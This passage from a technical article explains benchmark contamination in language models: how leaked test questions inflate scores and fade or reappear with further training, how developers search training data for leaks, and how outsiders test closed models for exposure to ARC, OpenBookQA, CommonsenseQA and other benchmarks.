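The effect kept shrinking only when the later text was new. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, it shrank at first but then levelled off above zero. Questions whose copies were spread evenly through training kept a larger advantage than those whose copies came mostly near the end.

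Bordt and colleagues repeated the test on a version of OLMo-7B saved partway through pre-training. They inserted four copies of every question from ARC-Easy, PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which raised scores by 17 points on average. They then continued normal training for 25,000 steps, or 13% of the remaining steps, and 87% of the gain disappeared. ARC-Easy and WinoGrande scores no longer differed significantly from those of the clean model, while PIQA and HellaSwag scores were still about 2 points higher. This is the most useful result for judging old web leaks of ARC questions, although the experiment did not include ARC-Challenge.

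Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. If *γᵢ* is the learning rate at step *i* and *λ* is the strength of the decay, the share of an update made at step *t*₁ that directly remains at step *t*₂ is

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

In the four settings that Bordt and colleagues tested, the models forgot the inserted questions faster than this formula predicts, so the researchers treat its prediction as a rough minimum rate of forgetting. By this estimate, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training by the end, and Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the data from the first 10%. These estimates are less certain than the experimental results, because an early update also influences all the later ones, even after its direct contribution has decayed.

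### Leaks during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning lacks most of these conditions for forgetting. It comes at or near the end of training, uses far less data than pre-training, and often repeats the same examples several times. Bordt and colleagues studied only pre-training, which they note differs from fine-tuning on a small dataset because of forgetting.

The difference is large in a typical fine-tuning run. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 11,866 worked solutions, making five passes through the data in batches of 128, or about 460 steps. The learning rate peaked at 0.00004 and the weight decay was zero, so *w* stayed at exactly 1. Even with a weight decay of 0.1, *w* would have ended above 0.998, and bringing it down to 0.05 would have taken about 750,000 steps at the peak learning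 rate. Later examples can still overwrite what a model learned from earlier ones, but weight decay adds almost nothing to this forgetting.

Wang and colleagues also ran a stress test with two versions of the same model. One trained on 15,000 clean examples. The other trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks, 13,735 examples in all. Their scores, in percent, were:

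| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Clean data | With leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 198 | 41.7 | 59.1 |
| OlympiadBench | mathematics | 674 | 50.8 | 58.5 |
| Minerva Math | quantitative problems | 272 | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| AIME 2024 | mathematics | 30 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2025 | mathematics | 30 | 21.7 | 40.0 |
| AMC 2023 | mathematics | 40 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
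| Average | | | 42.5 | 53.3 |

The average rose by 10.8 points. GPQA-Diamond, the only multiple-choice science test of the six, rose by about 17 points. On GPQA-Diamond and Minerva Math, the contaminated model beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

Leaked questions made up 27% of the contaminated data in the stress test, a much larger share than an accidental leak would normally have. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had already been through extensive reasoning training, on leaked questions alone, and its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 43.9% to 53.2%. The score reached only 45.8% when they mixed in clean examples. If a few of CommonsenseQA's validation questions got into a mixture of millions of examples, the gain would probably be much smaller than in the stress test.

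The study is less clear on how long such a gain lasts. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues leaked half of each benchmark, and the contaminated model averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model tuned only on clean data. After four more passes over clean data, the contaminated model scored 47.5%, and the researchers conclude that it had not forgotten the leak. But they report no score for a clean model given the same four extra passes, which might also have improved and so narrowed the gap.

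Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones, gives a fairer comparison because both models went through it. Afterwards, the contaminated model scored 45.6% and the clean one 40.5%, so the gap shrank from 8.8 to 5.0 points. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model with the clean one before its reinforcement learning. The same experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct left a gap of 6.3 points, down from 7.4. Further training seems to reduce the gain from a late leak without removing it, at least in runs this short.

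### Early leaks that reappear after tuning

An early leak whose effect seems to have faded can affect scores again after later tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested this on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They continued each model's pre-training on 25 billion tokens, once with clean data and once with five copies of two test sets in the first 2 billion tokens. The test sets were GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. By the end of training, the contaminated and clean models scored almost the same.

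The researchers then gave both versions clean post-training on the benchmarks' training splits, using either supervised fine-tuning (the usual form of instruction tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers) or reinforcement learning. In nearly every comparison they report, the contaminated model again led by more than 2 points, and the lead reached 4 points for the smallest model.

Supervised fine-tuning restored the advantage only on the leaked tests. With reinforcement learning, part of it carried over to GSMPlus (altered versions of GSM8K's questions) and HumanEval, two related tests that had not leaked. On the mathematics tests, the gap between leaked and unleaked questions was larger for bigger models after supervised fine-tuning, but smaller for them after reinforcement learning. The advantage on unleaked tests suggests that some models had learned something useful from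 the leaked solutions beyond the answers to particular questions.

These gaps are small given the number of test questions. When two models each score around 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 3.7 points. The same pattern across several models is more convincing than any single gap, but the margins don't account for chance differences between training runs.

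Other studies disagree about how later fine-tuning changes the effect of a leak. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) found that, on programming tasks, large-scale fine-tuning removed the effect of earlier leaks in small models such as GPT-2. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) fine-tuned models on the training split of MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that the result depended on how many copies of the test set had been in the pre-training data. Fine-tuning made the models better at predicting the test solutions when there had been fewer than ten copies, but worse when there had been more than ten, perhaps because it disturbed solutions they had memorised.

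The same sequence could easily occur with ARC. A model might meet some of ARC's test questions on web pages during pre-training, forget most of them, and later train on ARC's training split through the Flan collection. If the results from mathematics and programming carry over, that tuning could restore part of the leak's effect, and the gain would look like an ordinary benefit of training on that split. None of these studies tested this on ARC, OpenBookQA or CommonsenseQA.

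### Questions with the same meaning

A training example can give away a test question without sharing its wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such an example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They searched for semantic duplicates in the public training data of Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo 2, using a 1% sample of the pre-training text and all the instruction data: about 2 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. They used a program to find the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, then had a language model judge which were duplicates.

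The results varied greatly between the four benchmarks they checked:

- Every problem in MBPP had at least one semantic duplicate.
- So did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and many of the duplicates were in the instruction data.
- MuSR's murder mysteries, which are long stories with two suspects, had none.
- At least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this error.

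The CodeForces figure depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. The judge compared each problem with the 100 closest texts, and the problem was counted if the judge accepted even one. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated texts, about 63% of problems would have at least one false match. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. They also found that the first judge missed some real duplicates. The MBPP result is more reliable because the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of its problems.

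To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on worked solutions to half of a benchmark's questions, using either exact copies or new versions with the same underlying problem. They then tested it on both halves. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ranges where they tried several kinds of new version:

| Benchmark | Before tuning | Exact copies, same half | Exact copies, other half | New versions, same half | New versions, other half |
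|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |

Memorised answers cannot explain the MuSR result, because the model improved just as much on stories it had not trained on. It had apparently learned how this kind of story works, which is closer to the effect of a training split than of leaked test questions. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied problems, as one would expect from memorisation. Training on new versions of the MBPP problems also raised the model's HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so part of what it learned was useful on another benchmark. On ZebraLogic, the new versions hardly helped and sometimes hurt performance.

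Training on texts that were merely similar to the test questions brought no clear gain on any of the three benchmarks. ARC-Challenge served only as a comparison for ZebraLogic, and its score stayed near 50%, so practising logic puzzles did not help with science questions. This comparison does not measure the effect of training on duplicates of ARC's own questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic dose, based on their estimate from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test problem. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary instruction examples with four new versions of each of 125 MuSR stories. After ten passes over the data, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those stories than versions tuned on clean data, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125. For Olmo 3, part of the gap on the other stories arose because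 the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The dose is realistic for simple programming exercises, which are common online, but not for MuSR, since the search found no natural duplicates of its stories.

This study did not search for duplicates of OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA or ARC questions. Such duplicates may be common, because short questions about everyday facts are more like MBPP's simple exercises than like long murder mysteries. But they are hard to tell apart from ordinary study material. A school worksheet that asks which spoon heats up fastest teaches the same fact as a textbook sentence about metal, and learning such facts elsewhere does not make an OpenBookQA score misleading.

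## Searching the training data for benchmark questions

When a developer publishes a model's training data, anyone can search the data for a benchmark's questions and need not rely on dataset lists. A thorough search starts with cheap checks and leaves the expensive ones for last:

1. Check file names and metadata for the benchmark and for datasets made from it.
2. Strip the template text, leaving the question and its options.
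3. Look for exact copies of the question.
4. Look for shared word sequences, which can survive small changes.
5. Look for texts with a similar meaning, which may share hardly any wording with the question.
6. Judge the remaining candidates, by hand or with a language model.

### Names, templates and exact copies

Metadata can identify a benchmark question without any text comparison. A row labelled "cos_e" contains a CommonsenseQA question, however much the template has changed it. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a paper on a theorem-proving model, treats a documented link to a benchmark problem as a confirmed match, just like identical text. Many collections have lost such labels, so the search usually has to cover the text as well.

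Before the search, the benchmark questions and the training data need the same clean-up. This usually means converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a model built mainly for Arabic, also merges spelling variants of the same Arabic letters. Instruction data also needs its templates removed, because thousands of unrelated examples may share a phrase such as "Answer this science question".

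Exact matching is the simplest text search. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's developers searched Llama 3's post-training data, which include its instruction data, for exact matches with the prompts of each benchmark. They score the tuned models on ARC-Challenge, among other benchmarks. An ARC question that had entered the data in one of P3's wordings would not have matched Meta's own prompt for that question, so the search could have missed it.

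### Matching word sequences

Most developers therefore compare shorter pieces of text. An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The *n*-gram overlap of a test question is the share of its *n*-grams that also occur in the training data. For a question *q* with *L* words, it is

$$\text{overlap}_n(q) = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-grams of } q \text{ found in the training data}}{L - n + 1}$$

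The denominator of the overlap score is the number of *n*-grams in the question. A question with fewer than *n* words has no *n*-grams, so its overlap is undefined. The searcher has to choose the window length *n* and the overlap threshold above which a question counts as found.

Developers have made these choices in different ways. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), set an early pattern that others copied. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a family of instruction-tuned models from the Allen Institute for AI, and its rule is designed for instruction data:

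| | GPT-3 | Llama 3, pre-training data | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark | 8 tokens | 8 tokens |
| What the searchers measure | whether the question shares any sequence with the data | share of the question's tokens that lie in sequences found anywhere in the data | share of the question's tokens that lie in sequences found in one training example |
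| Threshold | a single match | set separately for each benchmark | more than 50% |

OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training data for word sequences that also appeared in benchmark questions. They set the sequence length for each benchmark at the 5th percentile of its example lengths, with a minimum of 8 words and a maximum of 13. This gave 8 words for OpenBookQA, 11 for ARC-Easy and 12 for ARC-Challenge. They marked a question as "dirty" if it shared at least one sequence with the training data.

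For each benchmark, Meta's researchers chose the Llama 3 overlap threshold that produced the largest statistically significant estimate of how much overlap had raised scores. They classed 30% of CommonsenseQA and 21% of OpenBookQA as contaminated, but because the thresholds differed, these percentages do not show that CommonsenseQA had leaked more. Choosing the largest estimate should also exaggerate the effect, yet the estimated gains were under 1 point for CommonsenseQA and about 3 points for OpenBookQA, compared with over 14 points for HellaSwag.

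Llama 3's measure has a weakness that Meta had already described in *Llama 2* (2023). The matching sequences may come from many different documents, in which case the whole question probably never appeared in one place in the training data. To reduce this problem, Meta's researchers repeated the Llama 2 analysis with minimum match lengths from 10 to 50 tokens. They also allowed small differences between matching sequences. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), which compares the settings of earlier models, lists Llama 2's window as 10 tokens with up to four skips.

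The Tulu 3 rule requires all matches to come from the same training example, so matches scattered across different examples don't count. Its developers search only the prompts because other models have often rewritten the answers, which makes the method suitable for distilled collections such as OpenOrca. They then call a training set contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the questions in any one evaluation. For OpenBookQA, which has 500 test questions, this threshold would allow up to ten matched questions.

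The amount of text covered by a window of a fixed number of tokens depends on the language and on the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The developers of Jais 3 found that one common tokenizer produced 4.17 tokens per Arabic word, while their own produced 1.86. An 8-token window therefore covers fewer than two Arabic words with the first and about four with the second.

### A question with six words

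One OpenBookQA question consists of the words "Predators eat" and the options "lions", "humans", "bunnies" and "grass". It has only six words, so a search for matching 8-word or 13-word sequences would not find it, however many copies the training data contained. OpenAI's researchers ignored examples under eight words when they filtered GPT-3's training data, and their overlap analysis would have counted this question as clean.

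Searching by characters doesn't help with short questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a system for searching very large text collections, with a contamination check based on 50-character strings. A question counts as "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings appear in the data and as "clean" if fewer than 20% do. The check uses only the question, without the options, so "Predators eat", with 13 characters, is too short to contain a 50-character string. The heat question ("Which of these would let the most heat travel through?") has 54 characters. Moving the window forward by one word leaves fewer than 50, so the check has only one string to look for and the result must be 0% or 100%.

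With a 5-word window, the question "Predators eat" and its options yield two sequences. Both match a copy that lists the options in the same order with nothing between them, but neither matches a copy whose template puts letters before the options. Adding the same letters to the test question lengthens it from six words to ten, so even an 8-word window can find copies, though only those that use the same lettering.

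### Templates and reordered options

Longer questions can also slip through once a template has changed them. The heat question has 10 words and its four options have 22, which makes 25 sequences of 8 words and 20 sequences of 13. Suppose a searcher looks for this 32-word text, ignoring punctuation, in a training set that contains the question in one of the following forms:

| Form in the training data | 8-word sequences found | 13-word sequences found | Words inside 8-word matches |
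|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 25 of 25 | 20 of 20 | 32 of 32 |
| with the word "OPTIONS" before the options | 18 of 25 | 10 of 20 | 32 of 32 |
| the same, with the options in reverse order | 3 of 25 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 32 |
| the same, in the original order but lettered A to D | 3 of 25 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 32 |

No option is longer than six words, so every 8-word sequence among the options spans at least two of them. Reordering or lettering the options breaks all of these sequences. GPT-3's rule would still flag the question, because it uses an 8-word window for OpenBookQA and needs only one match. There would be no match with a 13-word window. Under Tulu 3's rule, counting words as tokens, the share of matched tokens falls from 100% to 31%, so the question passes as clean.

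Searching for the question without its options restores the match, since all ten words of the question are intact. Another remedy is to search for the question and the options separately. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build pre-training data, flags a text if it contains an MMLU question and any one of its options, so the order of the options makes no difference. This rule flagged 0.007% of the samples in the study's main dataset.

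The Allen Institute for AI's search tool, decon, also splits each test item into parts. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that decon starts from the question and treats the answer and any accompanying passage as supporting evidence. A strong match on a distinctive question needs no supporting evidence. The answer matters more when the question carries little information or has been edited. Jais 3's developers also use decon and report that it gives rare words more weight than common ones. A two-word stem such as "Predators eat" still gives decon very little to match.

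### False alarms from short windows

A shorter window can catch short questions, but it also matches unrelated text. A 2-word window would match the question stem "Predators eat" with almost any page about food chains. Requiring one of the answer options as well would not fix this, because a sentence such as "Predators eat the animals that eat grass" contains both the stem and an incorrect option (the correct answer is "bunnies").

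The same difficulty arose in *Latxa* (2024), a paper on a language model for Basque, with an exam benchmark whose questions have a median length of four words. The paper reports overlap at several window lengths for each benchmark, because sequences of one to five words are often just common combinations and more matches were expected at short lengths.

Longer windows also produce false alarms. In *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, an 8-token search flagged 3 of 500 competition mathematics problems. All three matches were stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a set of open models, reports removing 60,367 of 346,751 examples (17.4%) from one multilingual instruction dataset. It attributes most of these removals to false positives, which it describes as common in multilingual data. Most of the other instruction datasets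 lost less than 1% of their examples.

A match can also be real but harmless. GPT-3's training data overlapped with 94% of the examples in DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark. OpenAI's researchers confirmed that the matching documents contained the passages, which the model is given during the test anyway, but not the questions or answers. On MMLU, the 8-token search for Llama 3 flagged so many questions that Meta could not estimate the overlap's effect on scores.

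Developers try to limit false alarms in several ways. OpenAI ignored 13-word sequences that appeared in more than ten training documents, because most were legal boilerplate or well-known phrases. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, raised decon's window for questions from 5 tokens to 8. For daVinci-Prover, a matching theorem statement counts as confirmed only if it has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. These safeguards all make it harder to find a copy of a short OpenBookQA question. For this benchmark, it is better to search the stems with a short window and have someone check the results.

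### How much of each benchmark is on the web

Because of these choices, the published overlap rates for one benchmark can differ several-fold. In *GLaM* (2021), Google's researchers applied nearly the same rule as OpenAI to a model that trained on 1.6 trillion tokens. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched the web instead of a particular model's training data. The table gives the share of each benchmark's questions that each search flagged, with a dash where the researchers report no figure:

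| Search | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6% | – | 4% | 3% |
| FLAN | 15% | – | 20% | 16% |
| *GLaM* (validation splits) | 20% | – | 32% | 32% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 30% | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | – | 1.6% | – | 28.7% |

The first three searches used almost the same rule, so their results differ mainly because of the training data and the split. OpenAI had also tried to remove 13-word matches from GPT-3's data beforehand, which probably lowered its rates. The two figures for CommonsenseQA differ by a factor of almost twenty because Llama 3's rule counts pieces of a question wherever they occur, while Li and colleagues look for the whole question together with its answer.

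They first combined each question and its right answer, without the wrong options, into a single query and searched for it with Microsoft's Bing. They then checked whether the matching page was in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pre-training. To count as a match, the page had to score above 0.75 on METEOR recall, a measure of shared wording that tolerates inserted phrases and different word forms. The matching words also had to come from a stretch of text no more than twice as long as the query.

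Of CommonsenseQA's 1,221 validation questions, 44 were found online and 20 were on pages in Common Crawl, 17 of them with the answer. The rate was higher for HellaSwag (12.4%) and MMLU (29.1%). Li and colleagues suggest that exam questions spread because people share and discuss them, which fits the high rate for ARC-Challenge. They link HellaSwag's rate to WikiHow, the popular how-to site that supplied its passages, and note that ConceptNet, the source of CommonsenseQA's concepts, is less widely known.

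Developers filter Common Crawl heavily, so a page in the archive may not be in a model's training data. The search also missed anything that Bing did not return. The 1.6% figure is still a plausible estimate of accidental leakage from web pages, and it hardly changed over the three years that Li and colleagues compared.

The low rate comes from a web search for the validation questions only, so it does not measure overlap with instruction mixtures. P3 contains CommonsenseQA's training questions through CoS-E, which takes them directly from the dataset's files. A developer can download the complete benchmark even if no web page quotes any of it. CommonsenseQA may well be among the benchmarks most exposed in instruction data while also being among the least contaminated in ordinary web text.

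*FLUX* (2026) gives a similar result for OpenBookQA. The developers of this pre-training dataset used decon to search about 62 million documents for questions from nine benchmarks, including OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and both parts of ARC. They found 243 documents with exact or nearly exact matches. Almost half matched MMLU, and only one matched OpenBookQA. This is good evidence that OpenBookQA's questions rarely appear word for word on ordinary web pages, but not evidence about whether a model that later trains on Flan 2022 has seen them.

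### Matching by meaning

A training example can contain a test question without sharing any long sequence of words with it. "What conducts heat best: denim trousers, a metal spoon, candyfloss or a cotton cap?" rewords the heat question, but a search for 8-word sequences would not find it. Such a search would also miss a translation. K2-Horizon's developers acknowledge that their search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. The usual reference for this problem is *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), by Yang, Chiang and colleagues.

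To find such copies, searchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists **u** and **v** is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

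A value near 1 means that the two texts are very close in meaning, as measured by the embedding model. The decontamination toolkit released with Tulu 3 can search by embedding similarity or by matching word sequences. *Optimsyn* (2026), which presents a method for generating training data, used both. It took the highest similarity between a text and any test question as the text's contamination score and removed texts that scored above a threshold.

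CommonsenseQA shows why a similarity threshold isn't enough. Its training and validation questions often share a source concept but have different answers. Two questions about what a person might find at a river could be very similar in topic, style and options without either revealing the other's answer. A threshold low enough to catch real paraphrases would also flag pairs like this. The pairs therefore have to be read individually, and with millions of training examples, a language model usually does the reading, as in Spiesberger and colleagues' search of Olmo 3's data.

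### The pipeline for Nemotron 3.5

NVIDIA describes one of the most detailed pipelines of this kind in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Its developers used it on the data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each training example goes through four stages:

1. **Normalise.** The program keeps only the user's request and removes template text that recurs across the dataset.
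2. **Shortlist.** It compares the example with every benchmark question in two ways, by shared sequences of 8 and 13 words and by embedding similarity. For the embeddings it cuts both texts into overlapping pieces, so that a question hidden in a long prompt can still stand out. At most 24 examples per benchmark question go on to the next stage, and only if they pass a minimum score.
3. **Judge.** Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads each pair. It chooses one of six labels, four of which count as contamination: a direct copy, a paraphrase, a problem whose solution yields the benchmark's answer, and a problem that differs only in surface details or numbers. It also rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the example would give.
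4. **Remove.** The developers delete the example if any pair gets one of those four labels and a rating of at least 3.

NVIDIA tested the method by altering benchmark questions in 13 ways and mixing them with unaltered questions from other benchmarks on similar subjects. The altered questions came from GPQA-Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. On Terminal-Bench, matching word sequences alone found 26.3% of the altered questions, comparing embeddings alone found 61.2%, and the judge found 87.5%. The judge found 79.1% on GPQA-Diamond. It wrongly flagged only one of 12,763 unrelated pairs.

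The results for particular changes, in percent, combine all three methods:

| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| placed among other questions | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| some words reordered | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| paraphrased | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| translated | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| cut down to its beginning | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| made more general | 73.6 | 65.0 |
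| some words deleted | 67.1 | 55.3 |

Some questions were altered so heavily that the original could no longer be identified from them, so the lowest figures somewhat understate how well the pipeline works. NVIDIA attributes the weaker results on GPQA-Diamond to its short multiple-choice questions, which contain less distinctive text than Terminal-Bench's long task descriptions. Many questions in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA are even shorter, so the pipeline would probably miss more of them.

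In the real training data, the pipeline removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the total. These examples matched 1,808 questions, or 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks that NVIDIA checked. About 70% of the matched questions came from MMLU-Pro, and eight benchmarks had no matches. A search for English word sequences would have missed some of the mathematics problems, which had been translated into Chinese and changed to ask for a different quantity, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

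OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC are not among the 30 benchmarks. NVIDIA reports scores on all three for the base models, but the search covered post-training data, which those models had not yet been trained on. The 6.0% figure therefore cannot be used to assess overlap with these three benchmarks for either the base or the tuned models. Other developers' checks can have similar gaps. K2-Horizon's developers searched their data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. Anyone who tests the model on one of the other 190 cannot assume that its questions were removed.

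The difference between 0.09% and 6.0% also shows how a decontamination figure can mislead. Developers often report the share of training examples they removed, which is tiny for any large dataset. NVIDIA's percentages imply a total of about 23 million examples. If each of OpenBookQA's 500 test questions appeared once in that data, the full test set would make up only 0.002% of it. To judge a score, a reader needs the share of the benchmark's questions that matched.

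The limit of 24 candidates could matter especially for instruction data. A question in eleven P3 wordings, some of them repeated with solved examples or in translation, could have more than 24 copies, and the rest would never reach the judge. NVIDIA acknowledges that the pipeline keeps any contaminated example that the shortlist leaves out.

### Searching for the training questions as well

Decontamination normally means searching the training data for the questions used in scoring, so it does not detect exposure to a benchmark's training split. A mixture could contain all 4,957 of OpenBookQA's training questions, and a perfect search for the 500 test questions would still find nothing. A developer could then write that the data had been "decontaminated against OpenBookQA" even though the model had trained on thousands of the benchmark's questions.

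Better tools would still leave the training split in the data. An embedding search might shortlist some training questions because they resemble test questions in style and subject, but a careful judge would not flag them. NVIDIA instructs its judge to treat a pair as harmless if the two texts share only a topic, domain or format, and that describes most pairs of training and test questions in OpenBookQA. Treating such pairs as harmless is right for a search aimed at leaked test questions.

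The remedy is to search again for the benchmarks' training questions. OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC have a total of 18,068 such questions, fewer than the roughly 30,000 benchmark questions that NVIDIA searched for. CommonsenseQA's validation questions belong in the first search with the test questions.

Comparing the shares of training and test questions found can also show how the questions got into the data. Web pages that quote old school exams should contain ARC's training and test questions at roughly similar rates, because the exams existed before the questions were split. If a search finds 90% of the training questions and 5% of the test questions, someone almost certainly added the training split.

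A sample is often enough to establish exposure. If a mixture contains a share *s* of a benchmark's training questions, the probability that none of *m* randomly chosen training questions is in it is about

$$(1 - s)^m$$

If the mixture contains 1% of the split, a search for 300 randomly chosen questions has about a 5% chance of finding none. A random 5% of P3's prompts would contain 43% of the CommonsenseQA split, and at that level a search for ten questions has less than a 1% chance of finding none. These figures assume that the search detects every sampled question in the mixture, so short stems and heavily altered templates call for a larger sample and a manual check.

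## Testing a model whose training data are closed

If a developer keeps the training data private, outsiders cannot search them for benchmark questions. They can still test the model for behaviour that would be hard to explain unless it had trained on the benchmark, such as writing out a benchmark question that the prompt does not contain.

Some of these tests use only the model's written replies, so they work through an ordinary chat service. Others use the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. Anyone can compute those probabilities for a model with public weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, but companies rarely provide them in full for models that run only on their own servers.

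Depending on the test, a positive result can be strong evidence that a model was exposed to the benchmark, but a negative result is weaker evidence that it wasn't. Training on a question can raise a model's score without enabling the model to reproduce the question. Later training can also weaken the traces that these tests rely on.

### Completing a question or guessing a hidden option

One simple test is to give the model the first half of a benchmark question and ask for the rest. The tester repeats this for many questions and counts how often the reply matches the real ending. In *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), Golchin and Surdeanu found that some models could recreate a benchmark's questions when the prompt named the benchmark.

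Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that this test can give false alarms, because the prompt already contains half of the question and a model may complete the rest without having trained on it. For example, if a tester cuts ARC's mineral question after "Which property of a mineral can be determined", only a few endings sound natural, and "just by looking at it" is one of them. A match is stronger evidence of training if the model also supplies the answer options. Few models would follow OpenBookQA's heat question with "a calvin klein cotton hat" unless they had trained on it.

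Deng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2023), hide a wrong option instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies their test to 513 MMLU questions and six models:

1. Replace one wrong option with a blank.
2. Show the model the question and all the other options, and state which option is right.
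3. Ask for the original text of the missing option.
4. Count a partial match if at least half of the tokens agree.

A model can solve a question without knowing how its writer worded the wrong answers, so an exact match is strong evidence that the model saw the question in training. A partial match is much weaker evidence. If the hidden option is "a cotton candy at a store", the guess "a wooden spoon at a store" shares four of its six words. Some wrong options are also easy to guess exactly. Given "luster", "mass" and "hardness" for the mineral question, a model could guess "weight" without having seen it.

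The same paper blanks out the longest content word in each question and asks the model to restore it. It puts the chance of restoring the word without having seen the question at about 0.002%, but this assumes a random choice from the whole vocabulary. In "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?", the blank would replace "travel", which any competent language model might supply from context.

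Newly written questions give a better baseline. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed hidden options much less often on newly generated questions than on three existing benchmarks. Exposure to the existing benchmarks would explain this, but so would less predictable wrong options in the new questions. The two sets therefore need to be similar in style.

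CommonsenseQA's questions come in groups of three that share three answer options, and the random split puts about 80% of all questions in training. If all three questions in a group passed the dataset's checks, a validation question has about a 96% chance of sharing those options with at least one training question. A model trained only on the training split could therefore restore a hidden option in a validation question. A test for leakage of the validation questions should instead hide one of the two wrong options that the writer added for that question alone.

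### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

A benchmark file lists its questions in a fixed, often arbitrary order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses that order to test for contamination. A model that trained on the file may assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than to the same questions shuffled.

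In its simplest form, the test computes the probability of the whole text in the published order and in *m* random orders. If *b* of the shuffled versions are at least as probable as the original, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

If the original beats all 999 shuffled versions, *p* is 0.001. Most benchmarks are too long for a model to process at once, so testers divide them into pieces and combine the results.

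Unlike the others, this test has a guaranteed limit on false positives. If the order is arbitrary and the model has not trained on the file, *p* will fall below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. Oren and colleagues ran the test on four public models and found little evidence of widespread, strong contamination.

The guarantee applies to each comparison separately. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) applies the test to 14 models and four benchmarks at a threshold of 0.05, and flags OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With 56 comparisons, one would expect almost three false alarms even if no model had trained on any of the benchmarks. OLMo-7B's training data are public, so searching them could settle whether the model trained on TruthfulQA.

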